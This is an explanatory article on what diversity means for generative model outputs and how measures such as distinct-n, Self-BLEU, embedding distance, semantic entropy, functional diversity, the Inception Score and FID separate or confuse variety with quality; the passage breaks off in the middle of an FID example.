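# What diversity means for the outputs of generative models, and why it must be measured apart from quality

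## What does it mean for a model's outputs to be diverse?

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a large collection of examples, such as pictures, paragraphs, music or molecular structures, and then produces new items of the same kind. Each item it produces is called a sample. Most generative models make random choices as they work, so the same request can yield a different sample each time. People who build or use these models usually ask how good the samples are. Diversity is a separate property. It is how much the samples differ from one another, and it is harder to define than quality.

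A set of outputs is diverse if it contains a wide range of meaningfully different outputs. Quality is how good each output is by itself. One kind of quality is fidelity, which is how closely an output resembles real data. Suppose someone asks two image generators for twenty pictures of a dog. One returns nearly the same superb picture of a terrier twenty times. The other draws a dozen breeds, but with missing legs and unrealistic fur. The second set is more diverse, but the first has higher quality.

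A single item cannot be diverse, as Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mind the Gap*. A judge can rate the quality of one picture in a set of twenty without seeing the others, but must see the whole set to assess its diversity. An average of individual ratings therefore does not measure variety, however accurate the ratings are, and it is highest when every picture is a copy of the best one. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes the result in language models trained by rewarding high-scoring outputs. The reward rises and each output looks good, while the loss of variety shows up only in measurements of the whole set, which the standard training routine mostly lacks.

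Real image generators behave somewhat like the two imaginary ones. *ACVA-Bench* (Wang, An et al., 2026) had six models illustrate 150 abstract concepts, such as loyalty, given only the word, and collected three pictures per concept from each model. GPT-Image-2 expressed the concept adequately in 90.4% of its pictures, the highest rate of the six, but its pictures varied least. For 112 of the 150 concepts, they fell in the lower half of all results both for how different the images looked and for how different their ideas were. It depicted marriage as wedding rings and hearts, and freedom as a bird in flight. Qwen-Image's pictures varied most, but only 12.7% of them expressed the concept adequately.

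Variety is not simply the reverse of quality. GLM-Image and Qwen-Image-2.0 both succeeded about half the time (48.7% and 53.6%), but the ideas in GLM-Image's pictures were clearly further apart, at an average distance of 0.262 against 0.194. No one could have told from the success rates alone which model was more varied.

### Distributions, modes and collapse

A generative model in effect learns a probability distribution, which gives each possible output some chance of appearing. The support is the set of outputs the model can produce, however rarely. A mode is a cluster of similar outputs, such as pictures of one dog breed. Mode collapse occurs when a model concentrates on a few modes and neglects the others. Researchers first encountered it in generative adversarial networks (GANs), a type of image generator that learns to fool a second network trained to spot fakes, but it also occurs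 in language models. A language model that keeps producing Star Wars imitations when asked for a story about an "evil empire" is a mild case.

A model's support can include outputs that are very unlikely under its distribution. The terrier generator might draw a poodle once in a million tries, so poodles are in its support, but users will almost never see one. Small samples can also miss less rare outputs. A breed that appears 1% of the time has only about an 18% chance of showing up at least once in twenty pictures. People who call a model diverse are therefore estimating a property of the model from the sets it happened to produce.

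### Coverage of meanings

Diversity is better defined as semantic coverage, meaning how much of the space of distinct meanings or contents a set of outputs reaches, than as the amount of difference in pixels or tokens (the words and word fragments that language models handle). Two photographs of the same terrier, taken a second apart, may differ in nearly every pixel, and two essays that make the same argument may share few phrases. Counting these differences therefore doesn't measure what most people want from variety. *Measuring Dataset Diversity from a Geometric Perspective* (Ba, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea when it refers to "meaningful variation across elements".

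Whether a model's outputs have become more diverse can depend on whether diversity means variety of wording or variety of meaning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared a language model from the Olmo 3 family before and after post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into a usable assistant. Each version wrote sixteen stories per prompt. With post-training, a score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while a score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Another language model judged the later stories better more than 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues use the term pseudo-diversity for images that vary in style and composition but share the same underlying idea.

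To compare the meanings of outputs, a program usually represents each one as an embedding, a list of numbers computed by a neural network that places similar items near one another in a space. A similarity function, also called a kernel, then scores how alike two outputs are, usually from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same). Peeperkorn and colleagues require that an item have similarity 1 with itself and that the order of the two items not affect the score.

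There are many ways to define similarity, so a diversity score means little unless we know which definition it uses. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) applied one diversity formula to nine sets of handwritten digits and changed only the features used to measure similarity. The set of artificially thickened digits ranked last when the features were raw pixels and first when they were the directions of edges in the image.

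Human judges also need to be told which attribute to compare. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, showed people pairs of image sets and asked which was more diverse. When the question named no attribute, answers matched the intended one 30.0% of the time for sets of four images and 26.7% for sets of eight, which the researchers regard as chance level. Naming the attribute, such as the color of the apples, raised accuracy to 82.5% and 53.3%. For the larger sets, having people first count the different values they saw brought accuracy to 77.9%. The researchers had built some sets to vary in a way that the answer key ignored, and judges who noticed that variation were marked wrong, so the low scores probably don't mean that people are bad at seeing variety.

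Albuquerque and colleagues also define coverage exactly. They call a set of pictures of one concept perfectly diverse if every possible value of every relevant attribute appears in at least one picture. If a bottle can be glass, plastic or metal, cylindrical or square, and open or closed, three pictures are enough, such as an open cylindrical glass bottle, a closed square plastic one and any metal one. The definition does not require all twelve combinations of these attributes. Real concepts have so many attributes that no finite set could meet even this weaker requirement, so in practice the researchers pick a few attributes that matter and measure those.

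### One prompt or many

A prompt is the request that a user gives the model. Variety among the answers to one prompt is different from variety among the answers to many, and Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, give a formula for each. Let D be any diversity measure, and let O₁ to Oₙ be the sets of outputs that a model gives for n different prompts. Then:

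within-prompt diversity = [D(O₁) + D(O₂) + … + D(Oₙ)] / n

across-prompt diversity = D(the set made of one output from each of O₁ … Oₙ)

A model that always answers "dog" with the same terrier, "cat" with the same tabby and "boat" with the same yacht has no within-prompt diversity but a respectable across-prompt score. Kirk and colleagues measured both kinds of diversity in language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Using 500 prompts and sixteen outputs per prompt, they found that RLHF reduced within-prompt diversity substantially, and across-prompt diversity to a lesser extent, compared with ordinary training on example answers.

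Neither figure can be interpreted without knowing the prompts. Any model that follows instructions will produce some variety across five hundred unrelated requests, but a single very detailed request leaves it almost nothing to vary. *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026), on image generators, defines diversity as variation in whatever the prompt leaves open, such as layout and style, while the requested content stays the same. Under that definition, drawing a cat when the user asked for a dog does not count as diversity.

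### Range and balance

Suppose two generators each produce 100 dog pictures. The first produces 91 terriers and one picture of each of nine other breeds. The second produces 25 pictures of each of four breeds. The first set has greater range, meaning how many kinds appear, and the second has better balance, meaning how evenly they appear. Which set is more diverse depends on how much weight we give to each.

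Ecologists ran into this long ago with species. Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*, illustrate balance with two communities of 300 animals in three species. One with 100 of each is more balanced, and so more diverse, than one with 150, 100 and 50. A standard way to put range and balance into a single figure is the effective number, a diversity score that reads as a count: a score of 5 means as varied as five equally common, wholly different items. If kind i makes up a share pᵢ of the set, one version is

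effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

This gives 3 for the even community and about 2.75 for the uneven one. The four-breed set scores 4, while the ten-breed set scores about 1.65 because nine of its breeds hardly ever appear. Other versions of the effective number give rare kinds more or less weight, so choosing a formula means deciding how much a rare kind should count.

Diversity has a third component, disparity, which is how different the kinds are from each other. The simple formula leaves it out by treating all kinds as equally different. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) follows a 2007 framework by Stirling that separates disparity from balance and variety (the paper's word for range). Five bird species and five insect species make a more disparate community than ten insect species. With generated outputs, the similarity function has to measure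 how different the kinds are.

### Who needs varied outputs

Estève and colleagues, following the philosopher Sahotra Sarkar, argue that the reason for wanting diversity should decide how one measures it. The main users want rather different things.

In drug search, a team looks for molecules with a high predicted score against a disease target, and most candidates fail later for reasons the prediction missed. If they all belong to one chemical series, a single flaw can rule out all of them. *MolRGen* (2026) therefore proposes rating a model on its best molecules, subject to a limit on how similar they may be to one another. *Test-Time Training Scaling Laws for Chemical Exploration in Drug Design* (2025) goes further and proposes redefining the task as finding all the promising molecules in chemical space. The range of good molecules found is what matters in this setting, and a few dozen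 near-copies of one waste some computing time but do little other harm.

Balance matters more when the outputs become training data for another model, since the next model can easily lose a kind of output that appears only once in a hundred examples. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that uniform synthetic data can lead to systemic bias and to model collapse (distinct from mode collapse), in which models trained on other models' output progressively lose variety. Ba and colleagues add that this happens without anyone planning it, because generated text and images end up in the online sources developers use for their next training set.

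Diversity also matters to people looking for ideas. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who brainstormed with ChatGPT came up with ideas that were less distinct from one another. Each participant may well have been satisfied with the help, since only someone comparing participants would see the sameness. Similarly, a single user has no reason to complain about getting one sensible answer to a disputed question, but if a model gives that answer to millions of people, many other reasonable views stop circulating.

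### Five requirements for a measure

Measures of diversity have multiplied, perhaps because they serve so many purposes. Estève and colleagues examined language processing papers with "diverse" or "diversity" in the title and found that only about 60% measured it. Those that did used roughly 80 measures under more than 100 names. In *Random Network Distillation as a Diversity Metric* (2020), Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues had earlier tried to set out what any good measure should do, and their five requirements are a useful standard for judging one.

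1. Diversity should increase as the support of the data widens. A collection of brown dogs should score lower than a collection of brown, black and white dogs. Fowl and colleagues add that this does not yet settle which kinds of additional data ought to count.
2. Diversity should reflect signal and not noise. People looking at static on a television do not notice that it differs from the static they saw last time, although the two patterns are probably far apart pixel by pixel. In text, swapping words for their synonyms can change a count of distinct words without adding any content.
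3. Quality and diversity are different, and a measure should separate them. Realistic images with very little variety should score low on diversity, and a large variety of unrealistic images should score high.
4. The measure should not depend on the training data. Some generators learn from a single photograph and produce many distinct images, so outputs can be more varied than what the model learned from, and the score should be able to show that. A model that merely memorizes its training data should not automatically get full marks. Two companies may also train face generators on separate private datasets, and an outsider should still be able to compare the variety of the faces.
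5. It should be possible to measure diversity on many kinds of data, images and text included.

The fourth requirement separates two families of measures. Reference-based measures compare the outputs with a reference set of real data, often the training data, while reference-free measures use only the outputs.

Fowl and colleagues use examples to argue for these proposed requirements, which the following sections test against measures and data. In the same paper, they introduce their own score, which uses a randomly initialized neural network. Mathematicians have stated stricter rules for diversity as formal axioms.

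One weakness of the five requirements is that they don't include balance. Fowl and colleagues do say in their introduction that diverse data should not concentrate on a small subset of modes, but a measure could meet all five requirements and still give the 91-terrier set a high score because it contains ten breeds.

Not everyone accepts the separation of quality from diversity. *Deconstructing Generative Diversity* (2025) defines generative diversity as a model's ability to produce "distinct yet high-quality outputs". This is reasonable, since few users want varied pictures that are badly drawn. But a generator that draws only good terriers and one that draws many breeds badly could both get a low score, and a developer would not know whether to improve variety or quality. Wang and colleagues measure variety among all the pictures and again among only those that express the concept adequately.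 The second figure is the one users care about, and having both lets a developer tell the two faults apart.

Two requirements on the list, rewarding wider support and ignoring noise, conflict with each other. Random static can in principle form any image, so its support is as wide as support can be, and a measure that followed the brown-dog rule literally would rank static as the most diverse collection of pictures possible. Avoiding that result requires judging which differences are real. The best tools for this are networks carefully trained on one type of data, but Fowl and colleagues wanted a measure that works on many types and hoped to avoid relying on such networks.

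## When is a difference between outputs real variety, and when is it noise?

Some arithmetic shows how badly a distance between raw pixels handles static. Let each pixel of a black-and-white picture be a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For two pictures x and y with N pixels each, a common distance is the root-mean-square difference:

d(x, y) = √[ Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² / N ]

Pixel distance can be larger between two samples of noise than between two pictures of different things. If every pixel in two frames of static is a separate random number between 0 and 1, the average squared difference is 1/6, and the distance between the frames is its square root, about 0.41. Suppose two photographs have the same background and a dog fills a quarter of each, but one dog is black (0) and the other a middling brown (0.4). The average squared difference is 0.25 × 0.4² = 0.04, so the photographs are only 0.2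 apart, about half the distance between the frames of static. If a picture of black and white stripes moves sideways by one stripe, every pixel flips and the distance is 1, the largest possible, even though the pattern is the same.

The formula compares each pixel only with the pixel in the same place and weights all pixels equally, whereas people respond to patterns across many pixels. Fowl and colleagues therefore rule out any pixel-level score based on entropy (a measure of how spread out and unpredictable a distribution is) unless it comes with a good measure of perceived similarity. They also checked their own random-network score against noise.

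Diffusion models, a common type of image generator, start from random noise and turn it into a picture step by step. Different starting noise does not always produce a meaningfully different picture. Yan, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Determinism of Randomness*, argue that most small changes to the starting noise barely alter what the finished picture means, while changes in a few directions alter it a great deal.

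One repair for images is to compare what a trained network computes from two pictures instead of comparing the pictures. Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, feeds both pictures through a network trained to recognize objects. It then takes the activations, the numbers that the network's units produce, at several layers, and scales them to a standard length at each position in the picture. The distance is

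LPIPS(x, y) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖ cₗ ⊙ (aₗₚ(x) − aₗₚ(y)) ‖²

where l runs over the layers, p over the Nₗ positions in a layer, a stands for the scaled activations, and ⊙ means multiplying item by item. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights c to human judgments: people saw a small patch of an image with two distorted versions of it, and picked the version that looked closer to the original. Averaging LPIPS over all the pairs in a set gives a diversity score.

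LPIPS is much closer to human vision than pixel distance, but it still compares each position in one picture with the same position in the other, so moving a dog from the left of the frame to the right counts as a difference. The human judgments behind it were also about distortions of a single patch, not whether two pictures show different things. LPIPS is probably better at detecting differences in appearance than in content.

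### Counting words and phrases

Variety in text can be noise. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* that a language model with random, untrained weights might write strings of tokens with a very varied vocabulary but no value.

The usual measures of variety in text count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. "The film was good" contains four 1-grams and three 2-grams. The simplest measure is distinct n-grams:

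distinct-n = (number of different n-grams in the set) / (total number of n-grams in the set)

Self-BLEU is slightly more complicated. BLEU is a score for machine translation that compares a sentence with one or more reference translations. Let pₙ be the share of the sentence's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Then, for n-grams up to length N (usually 4),

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

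where B is a penalty for sentences that are too short. Self-BLEU scores each sentence in a set with the other sentences as its references and averages the results, so a high value means that the set is repetitive.

Suppose a model writes five comments on a film:

- The film bored me.
- I found it dull.
- What a tedious movie.
- Such slow, lifeless cinema.
- Nothing there seemed interesting.

A second model writes five others:

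- The film was good.
- The film was bad.
- The film was long.
- The film was silent.
- The film was stolen.

The first set makes one point five times. Its 20 words are all different, as are its 15 2-grams, so distinct-1 and distinct-2 are both 1, the maximum. No sentence shares a word with any other, so Self-BLEU is 0, which also indicates maximum variety. The second set makes five different points, but has only 8 different words out of 20 (distinct-1 = 0.40) and 7 different 2-grams out of 15 (distinct-2 = 0.47). In each of its sentences, three of the four words and two of the three 2-grams occur elsewhere in the set, so Self-BLEU with N = 2 is √(3/4 × 2/3) ≈ 0.71. Both measures wrongly rank the first set as more varied.

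The problem remains in real sets of answers, though they are less extreme. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) gives two sets of five human replies to someone who asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. One set ranges from "Pretty much everything" to "Why do you even care?", while every reply in the other amounts to "not much". Counting single words gives distinct-1 values of 0.88 and 0.80, a small gap given how much the content differs.

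Distinct-n falls as outputs get longer, because long texts repeat common words more than short ones. Guo and colleagues correct for this by always counting over a random sample of 40,000 n-grams. Fowl and colleagues note that swapping words around at random can raise the count, so damaging a text can make it look more varied.

### Comparing meanings

The equivalent of LPIPS for text is a distance between embeddings. If e(s) is the embedding of sentence s, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings (1 when they point the same way), a set of n sentences has

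embedding diversity = average of [1 − cos(e(sᵢ), e(sⱼ))] over all n(n−1)/2 pairs

Tevet and Berant note that averaging any similarity function for two sentences over all pairs in a set, then reversing the sign, gives a measure of the set's diversity.

Guo and colleagues compared a measure of this type with distinct n-grams on the output of six language models across five writing tasks, including translation, summaries and stories. The correlation between the two measures was −0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, so models that used a wider vocabulary did not tend to express a wider range of meanings. Variety of sentence structure correlated better with variety of meaning, at 0.55.

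An average distance has a weakness of its own, which is that it doesn't tell anyone how many different things the outputs say. Ten answers that split evenly between two unrelated meanings have an average distance of 25/45, or about 0.56, if the distance is 0 within each group and 1 between the groups. Ten answers that are each 0.56 away from every other have the same average. (The Vendi Score, a later measure, turns the same similarities into an effective number.)

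### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy starts from groups of answers instead of distances. Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *Intent Factored Generation*, who take it from 2023 work by Kuhn and colleagues, use it to measure the variety of a language model's answers. The steps are:

1. Draw several answers to the same prompt.
2. For each pair, check whether each answer entails the other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is.
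3. Put answers that entail each other in both directions into one group.
4. Work out the share p of the answers that falls into each group g, and compute

semantic entropy = −Σ p(g) ln p(g)

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia ten times. Six answers name Canberra in various wordings, three name Sydney, and one names Melbourne. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90, which corresponds to an effective number of exp(0.90) ≈ 2.5 different answers. If all ten answers named Canberra in different words, the semantic entropy would be 0.

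Two-way entailment works well for answers of a few words, but it splits long answers that are nearly identical. If two biographies are the same except that one gives the year of a wedding and the other gives the name of a school, neither entails the other, and they go into separate groups. The effect grows quickly with length. Suppose an answer has ten optional details, and the model includes each one independently half the time. Two answers then contain the same details with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Ten such answers will almost certainly form ten groups and get an effective number of 10, the same as ten answers on unrelated subjects.

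Loosening the test fixes this but loses real differences. If entailment in one direction is enough, "she died in Paris" and "she died in Rome" can both join "she died in a European capital", so two contradictory answers end up in one group. The other option is to ask a language model whether two answers mean essentially the same thing. Ahmed and colleagues use language models for this step, and found the results consistent when they changed the judging model. This makes it less likely that the results depend on one model's errors, but it would not reveal errors that all the judging models share.

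A loose test also makes the groups unclear. With two-way entailment, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. If answers only have to be "essentially the same", a chain of small differences can connect two answers that no one would call alike, and someone has to decide where to split the chain.

### Checking the measures against people

People's judgments of variety are the obvious standard for all these measures, but Tevet and Berant found that they must be collected carefully. In pilot tests, people gave low marks for diversity to varied sets of bad answers. Tevet and Berant therefore asked paid online workers to rate the quality of one answer first, then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity. People also struggled with sets of more than ten answers. Rating a whole set at once worked better than rating the similarity of every pair and averaging, and cost about a third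 as much.

Tevet and Berant then built sets of answers whose variety they already knew. They gave workers the start of a story, a Reddit comment or the first three words of a line from a film. For the high-diversity set, each worker wrote five continuations that differed as much as possible in content and structure. For the low-diversity set, the same worker picked one of the five and reworded it five times, keeping the content the same. A good measure of content should separate the two kinds of set, while a measure of wording should do so poorly.

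The resulting benchmark, McDiv, contains about 6,000 sets. Distinct n-grams, averaged over lengths one to five, sorted 74–75% of them correctly with the best possible cut-off, compared with about 50% for guessing. Embeddings from the Sentence-BERT network sorted 83–90% correctly, depending on the type of prompt. The n-grams did so much better than guessing only because people who say different things usually use different words too. Tevet and Berant remark that it is almost impossible to change content without changing form.

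To remove this help, they selected about 3,000 sets so that the high- and low-diversity ones had matching scores for distinct n-grams. They also collected human ratings on 200 of these harder sets for each type of prompt. The table shows the share that each method sorted correctly with its best cut-off.

| Method | Story endings | Replies to comments | Three-word openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 57% | 46% | 56% |
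| Sentence-BERT embeddings | 85% | 79% | 88% |
| People's ratings | 90% | 85% | 94% |

The researchers chose the sets so that the n-gram score would fail. The informative result is that embeddings still worked fairly well when the wording was no help, and that people did better still.

A second experiment reversed the ranking. Tevet and Berant varied temperature, the setting that controls how readily a language model picks less likely words, from 0.2 to 1.2 and checked which measures tracked it. The number of distinct n-grams tracked it best, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.91 for the three types of prompt, against 0.69 to 0.81 for human ratings. At a low temperature, a model asked to end a story about a fire next door repeatedly wrote "It was a fire." At a high temperature, it wrote endings such as "It turned out to be a mechanic." The n-gram count rose, but much of the new variety was nonsense.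 They conclude that temperature mostly changes form, not content.

Ahmed and colleagues put the distinction between form and content into an equation. Treat each answer r as the product of an intent i (what to say) and a phrasing (how to say it), and let H stand for entropy. Then

H(r) = H(i) + H(r | i) − H(i | r)

The first term is the variety of intents, the second is the variety of phrasings for a given intent, and the third is the part of the intent that a reader could not recover from the answer. Raising the temperature throughout increases the entropy of both intent and phrasing, but mostly phrasing. The proposed remedy is to have the model write a short intent, such as a few keywords, at a high temperature, and then write the answer at a lower one.

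*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) found that the low-diversity sets in McDiv often reword one dramatic ending, which is more surprising to a language model than the typical sentence in a high-diversity set. A measure that responds to surprise can therefore gain or lose accuracy on McDiv for reasons unrelated to variety. The benchmark also contains only two levels of diversity, five different ideas or one idea five times, while most sets that real models produce fall in between.

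Khoriaty and colleagues measure diversity by how hard it is for a language model to predict one answer after reading the others. If the answers repeat each other, the last one is easy to predict. Random characters never become predictable, so this number alone would rank noise as highly diverse. They therefore multiply it by a coherence term, which is low when the model assigns each answer a low probability by itself. With the small model GPT-2 as the predictor, noise scored 0.04, against 0.26 for a coherent set with several distinct types of answer. With a stronger model, Qwen2.5-3B, however, a scrambled set scored 0.29 and the coherent one only 0.19. The coherence term is also a rough measure of quality, so it mixes quality into the score. On the part of McDiv where the measure did best, it sorted 84.6% of sets correctly, against 89.7% for Sentence-BERT.

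### What should differ depends on the task

So far, "different" has meant different in content, but for some requests different content is a fault. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may differ in method but should reach the same answer. Two stories should differ in plot, not just in the hero's name. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra builds a framework on this distinction, in which the purpose of a task (factual accuracy, usefulness to the user, representation of society, or safety) determines whether variation is good or bad.

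Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Output Homogenization is Task Dependent*, turned the idea into a measurement. They call two answers functionally diverse if a user would perceive them as meaningfully different for the task at hand, and they sort tasks into eight categories, each with its own account of what should vary:

| Category | Example | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Single correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
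| Several correct answers | Any one Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
| Random choice | Rolling an imaginary die | The option chosen |
| Problem with one solution | The number of divisors of 196 | The method |
| Open problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The solution |
| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Creative elements such as plot and genre |
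| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | The viewpoint |

A language model, given the category's definition, judges each pair of answers and scores it 1 if they differ in the way that the category allows for and 0 if they do not. To score a set, Jain and colleagues link every pair that the judge calls equivalent and count the separate clusters, so five answers can score from 1 to 5. This is one way to deal with chains of small differences, and it tends to undercount distinct answers. If A matches B and B matches C, all three count as one answer, even if the judge labelled A and C as different.

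#### The user study

To test the judges, the researchers hired 22 professional data annotators, who each labeled the same 105 pairs of answers from the language model GPT-4o. The pairs covered five prompts in each of seven categories and three ways of generating the answers. Some annotators judged whether the answers were meaningfully different in general, while others were given a definition of meaningful difference for each category. The two groups' majority votes had a correlation of 0.90, so people evidently adjust what they count as different to suit the task without being told to.

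The three language models that served as judges correlated at 0.83 to 0.88 with the annotators who had the definitions. Embedding distance correlated at 0.80. Vocabulary diversity, which is one minus the share of words two answers have in common, reached 0.64, and a measure based on how well the texts compress reached 0.26.

Overall, task-specific judges were only slightly better than embeddings. The gap was much wider for questions with a single correct answer, where the judges matched people perfectly and embedding distance had a correlation of only 0.43. These questions are hard for embeddings because two answers can have nearly the same form and subject but contradict each other. In one of the researchers' examples, a model asked which project won a software award in 2014 named Apache Hadoop in one answer and the Eclipse Project in another.

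For creative writing, the three judges scored between 0.41 and 0.83, and embeddings scored 0.66, higher than one of the judges. These figures are rough because each category had only 15 pairs. The annotators did not agree much on creative writing either. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, those given the definitions scored 0.33 for creative writing, compared with 0.67 overall. Measures of variety in stories may not be very accurate until people agree on what makes two stories different.

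The study has no human check for mathematics, the clearest case where answers should agree while methods differ. The researchers dropped that category after several annotators said they didn't know enough mathematics to follow the solutions.

#### Asking for the right kind of variety

Jain and colleagues also used the categories to get more varied answers. The model first classifies the prompt, then receives an instruction that says what should vary. For example, the instruction might say that a problem has one correct answer but each solution should use a different strategy. The model writes five answers, either all at once or one at a time with a new request for each. The researchers compared this method with ordinary sampling at several temperatures and with a general request for "different" answers, running 344 prompts from six datasets through five models.

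The results below are for Claude 4 Sonnet, with answers requested one after another. Each figure is the average number of functionally different answers out of five.

| Category | Ordinary sampling | Asked for a "different" answer | Told what should differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single correct answer | 1.28 | 1.60 | 1.08 |
| Several correct answers | 1.19 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Random choice | 2.14 | 4.93 | 5.00 |
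| Problem with one solution | 1.04 | 1.38 | 2.49 |
| Open problem or design | 1.40 | 4.02 | 4.94 |
| Encyclopedia question | 1.13 | 1.57 | 3.13 |
| Creative writing | 1.47 | 2.98 | 4.62 |
| Advice or opinion | 1.25 | 2.98 | 4.11 |

The specific instruction helped most with methods, perspectives and stories. The general request worked just as well when the kind of variation was obvious, as with naming a country or rolling a die. The specific instruction also removed unwanted variation from questions with one correct answer, where the general request had made things worse. The gains varied by model. For GPT-4o, the specific instruction in the same one-by-one format raised the number of methods for mathematics problems only from 1.24 to 1.31.

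A model can give the same answer to a factual question every time and still be wrong. Nearly all the prompts in the first category came from SimpleQA, a set of deliberately hard factual questions. At a medium temperature, GPT-4o gave an average of 2.11 different answers out of five and was right 36% of the time. When it wrote all five at once under an instruction to keep the answer the same, it gave exactly one answer per question and was right 28% of the time, a drop small enough to be chance. The variation at medium temperature was useful because it showed that the model didn't know the answer. Ahmed and colleagues describe semantic entropy as a measure of this kind of uncertainty, which an instruction to be consistent hides.

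Jain and colleagues also argue that the supposed trade-off between diversity and quality may come largely from poor measures of both. When they measured variety by vocabulary and judged quality with a general-purpose scoring model, more varied answers looked much worse. When they instead measured functional diversity and had language models grade each answer from 1 to 5 against a checklist written for the prompt, the average loss of quality across categories was small.

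Some losses were larger than the averages. When GPT-4o wrote five answers at once with the specific instruction, it scored 3.66 on open problems, compared with 4.66 for ordinary sampling at a medium temperature, and 3.39 on encyclopedia questions, compared with 4.41. Drops of about a point are large on a five-point scale, but perhaps unsurprising, since a fifth answer to the same question is likely to be worse than the first. The loss was also more noticeable for the two smaller open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. One suggested reason is that these models put only 56% and 46% of prompts into the right category, and so often received instructions to vary the wrong thing.

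## Why do common scores confuse quality with variety?

People who compare image generators have mostly relied on two scores, the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Each is a single number that depends on both the quality and the variety of the images.

### The Inception Score

The Inception Score began as a substitute for human raters. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, had asked online workers to tell generated images from real ones, and found that the results changed drastically once workers got feedback on their mistakes. They turned instead to Inception, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large labeled collection. For each generated picture x, Inception gives every class y a probability p(y|x). Averaging these over all the pictures gives p(y), the mix of classes in the whole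 set. Then

Inception Score = exp( average over x of Σ_y p(y|x) ln [ p(y|x) / p(y) ] )

In *A Note on the Inception Score*, Barratt and Sharma (2018) show that the part inside the exponential is a difference between two entropies:

ln(Inception Score) = H(y) − H(y|x)

H(y) is high when the set covers many classes evenly, and Salimans and colleagues meant it to stand for variety. H(y|x) is the average entropy of the class probabilities for one picture. It is low when each picture clearly shows one kind of object, which was their stand-in for quality. Since the exponential of an entropy is an effective number, the score is also a ratio:

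Inception Score = (effective number of classes in the whole set) / (effective number of classes for a typical picture)

Suppose one model draws perfectly clear pictures, but only of 100 classes, all equally often. Its Inception Score is 100/1 = 100. A second model draws all 1,000 classes equally often, but so badly that the Inception classifier splits its probability evenly among ten classes for every picture. Its score is 1,000/10, which is also 100.

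The Inception Score ranges from 1 to 1,000. To approach the maximum, a model needs only one picture per class, as long as Inception classifies each one with near certainty. It could memorize those 1,000 pictures from its training data and repeat them, an objection made by Fowl and colleagues and by *TinyGAN* (2020). Real photographs are often harder to classify. *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* (Ravuri and Vinyals, 2019) reports a score of only about 332 for ImageNet photographs at 256×256 pixels, so a model that repeated 1,000 well-chosen ones could score about three times as high as the full collection. A generator that draws only terriers, in widely varied settings and poses, scores 1 if Inception labels them all as the same breed.

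The quality half of the score is also easy to inflate. Barratt and Sharma started from random pixels and repeatedly adjusted each picture to raise the probability Inception gave to a chosen class, taking the 1,000 classes in turn. The results didn't look like photographs of anything, but they scored 986. Adjusting a GAN's pictures the same way gave a score of 900, at a time when the best published scores were around 10.

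Barratt and Sharma also object to using the score on other kinds of pictures. Developers often report Inception Scores for models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Inception's most common labels for the real CIFAR-10 photographs include "milk can" and "fox squirrel". The score treats low entropy in Inception's class probabilities as a sign of quality, but the average entropy for these photographs is 4.7 bits, which is closer to the 6.5 bits for random pixels than to the 2.0 bits for ImageNet photographs.

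### The Fréchet Inception Distance

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, objected that the Inception Score never looks at real images. Their replacement, FID, works as follows:

1. Run the real images through Inception and record, for each one, the 2,048 activations of a late layer, just before the class labels.
2. Compute the mean m and the covariance C of these activations. The covariance records how much each activation varies and how it varies together with the others.
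3. Do the same for the generated images, usually 50,000 of them.
4. Treat each set as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with that mean and covariance, and compute the Fréchet distance between the two clouds.

With r for real and g for generated, the formula is

FID = ‖m_r − m_g‖² + Tr( C_r + C_g − 2(C_r C_g)^(1/2) )

where Tr means adding up the diagonal of a matrix. The first part compares the centers of the clouds and the second compares their spread. Lower is better, and 0 means that the two means and covariances match. *TinyGAN* notes that FID catches the model with one picture per class, since that model has too little spread within each class.

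The two parts are easier to see in one dimension. Let the real data have mean m_r and standard deviation s_r, and the generated data m_g and s_g. The covariances are then just s_r² and s_g², so the second part is s_r² + s_g² − 2s_r s_g, and

FID = (m_r − m_g)² + (s_r − s_g)²

Suppose the real data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and compare three models:

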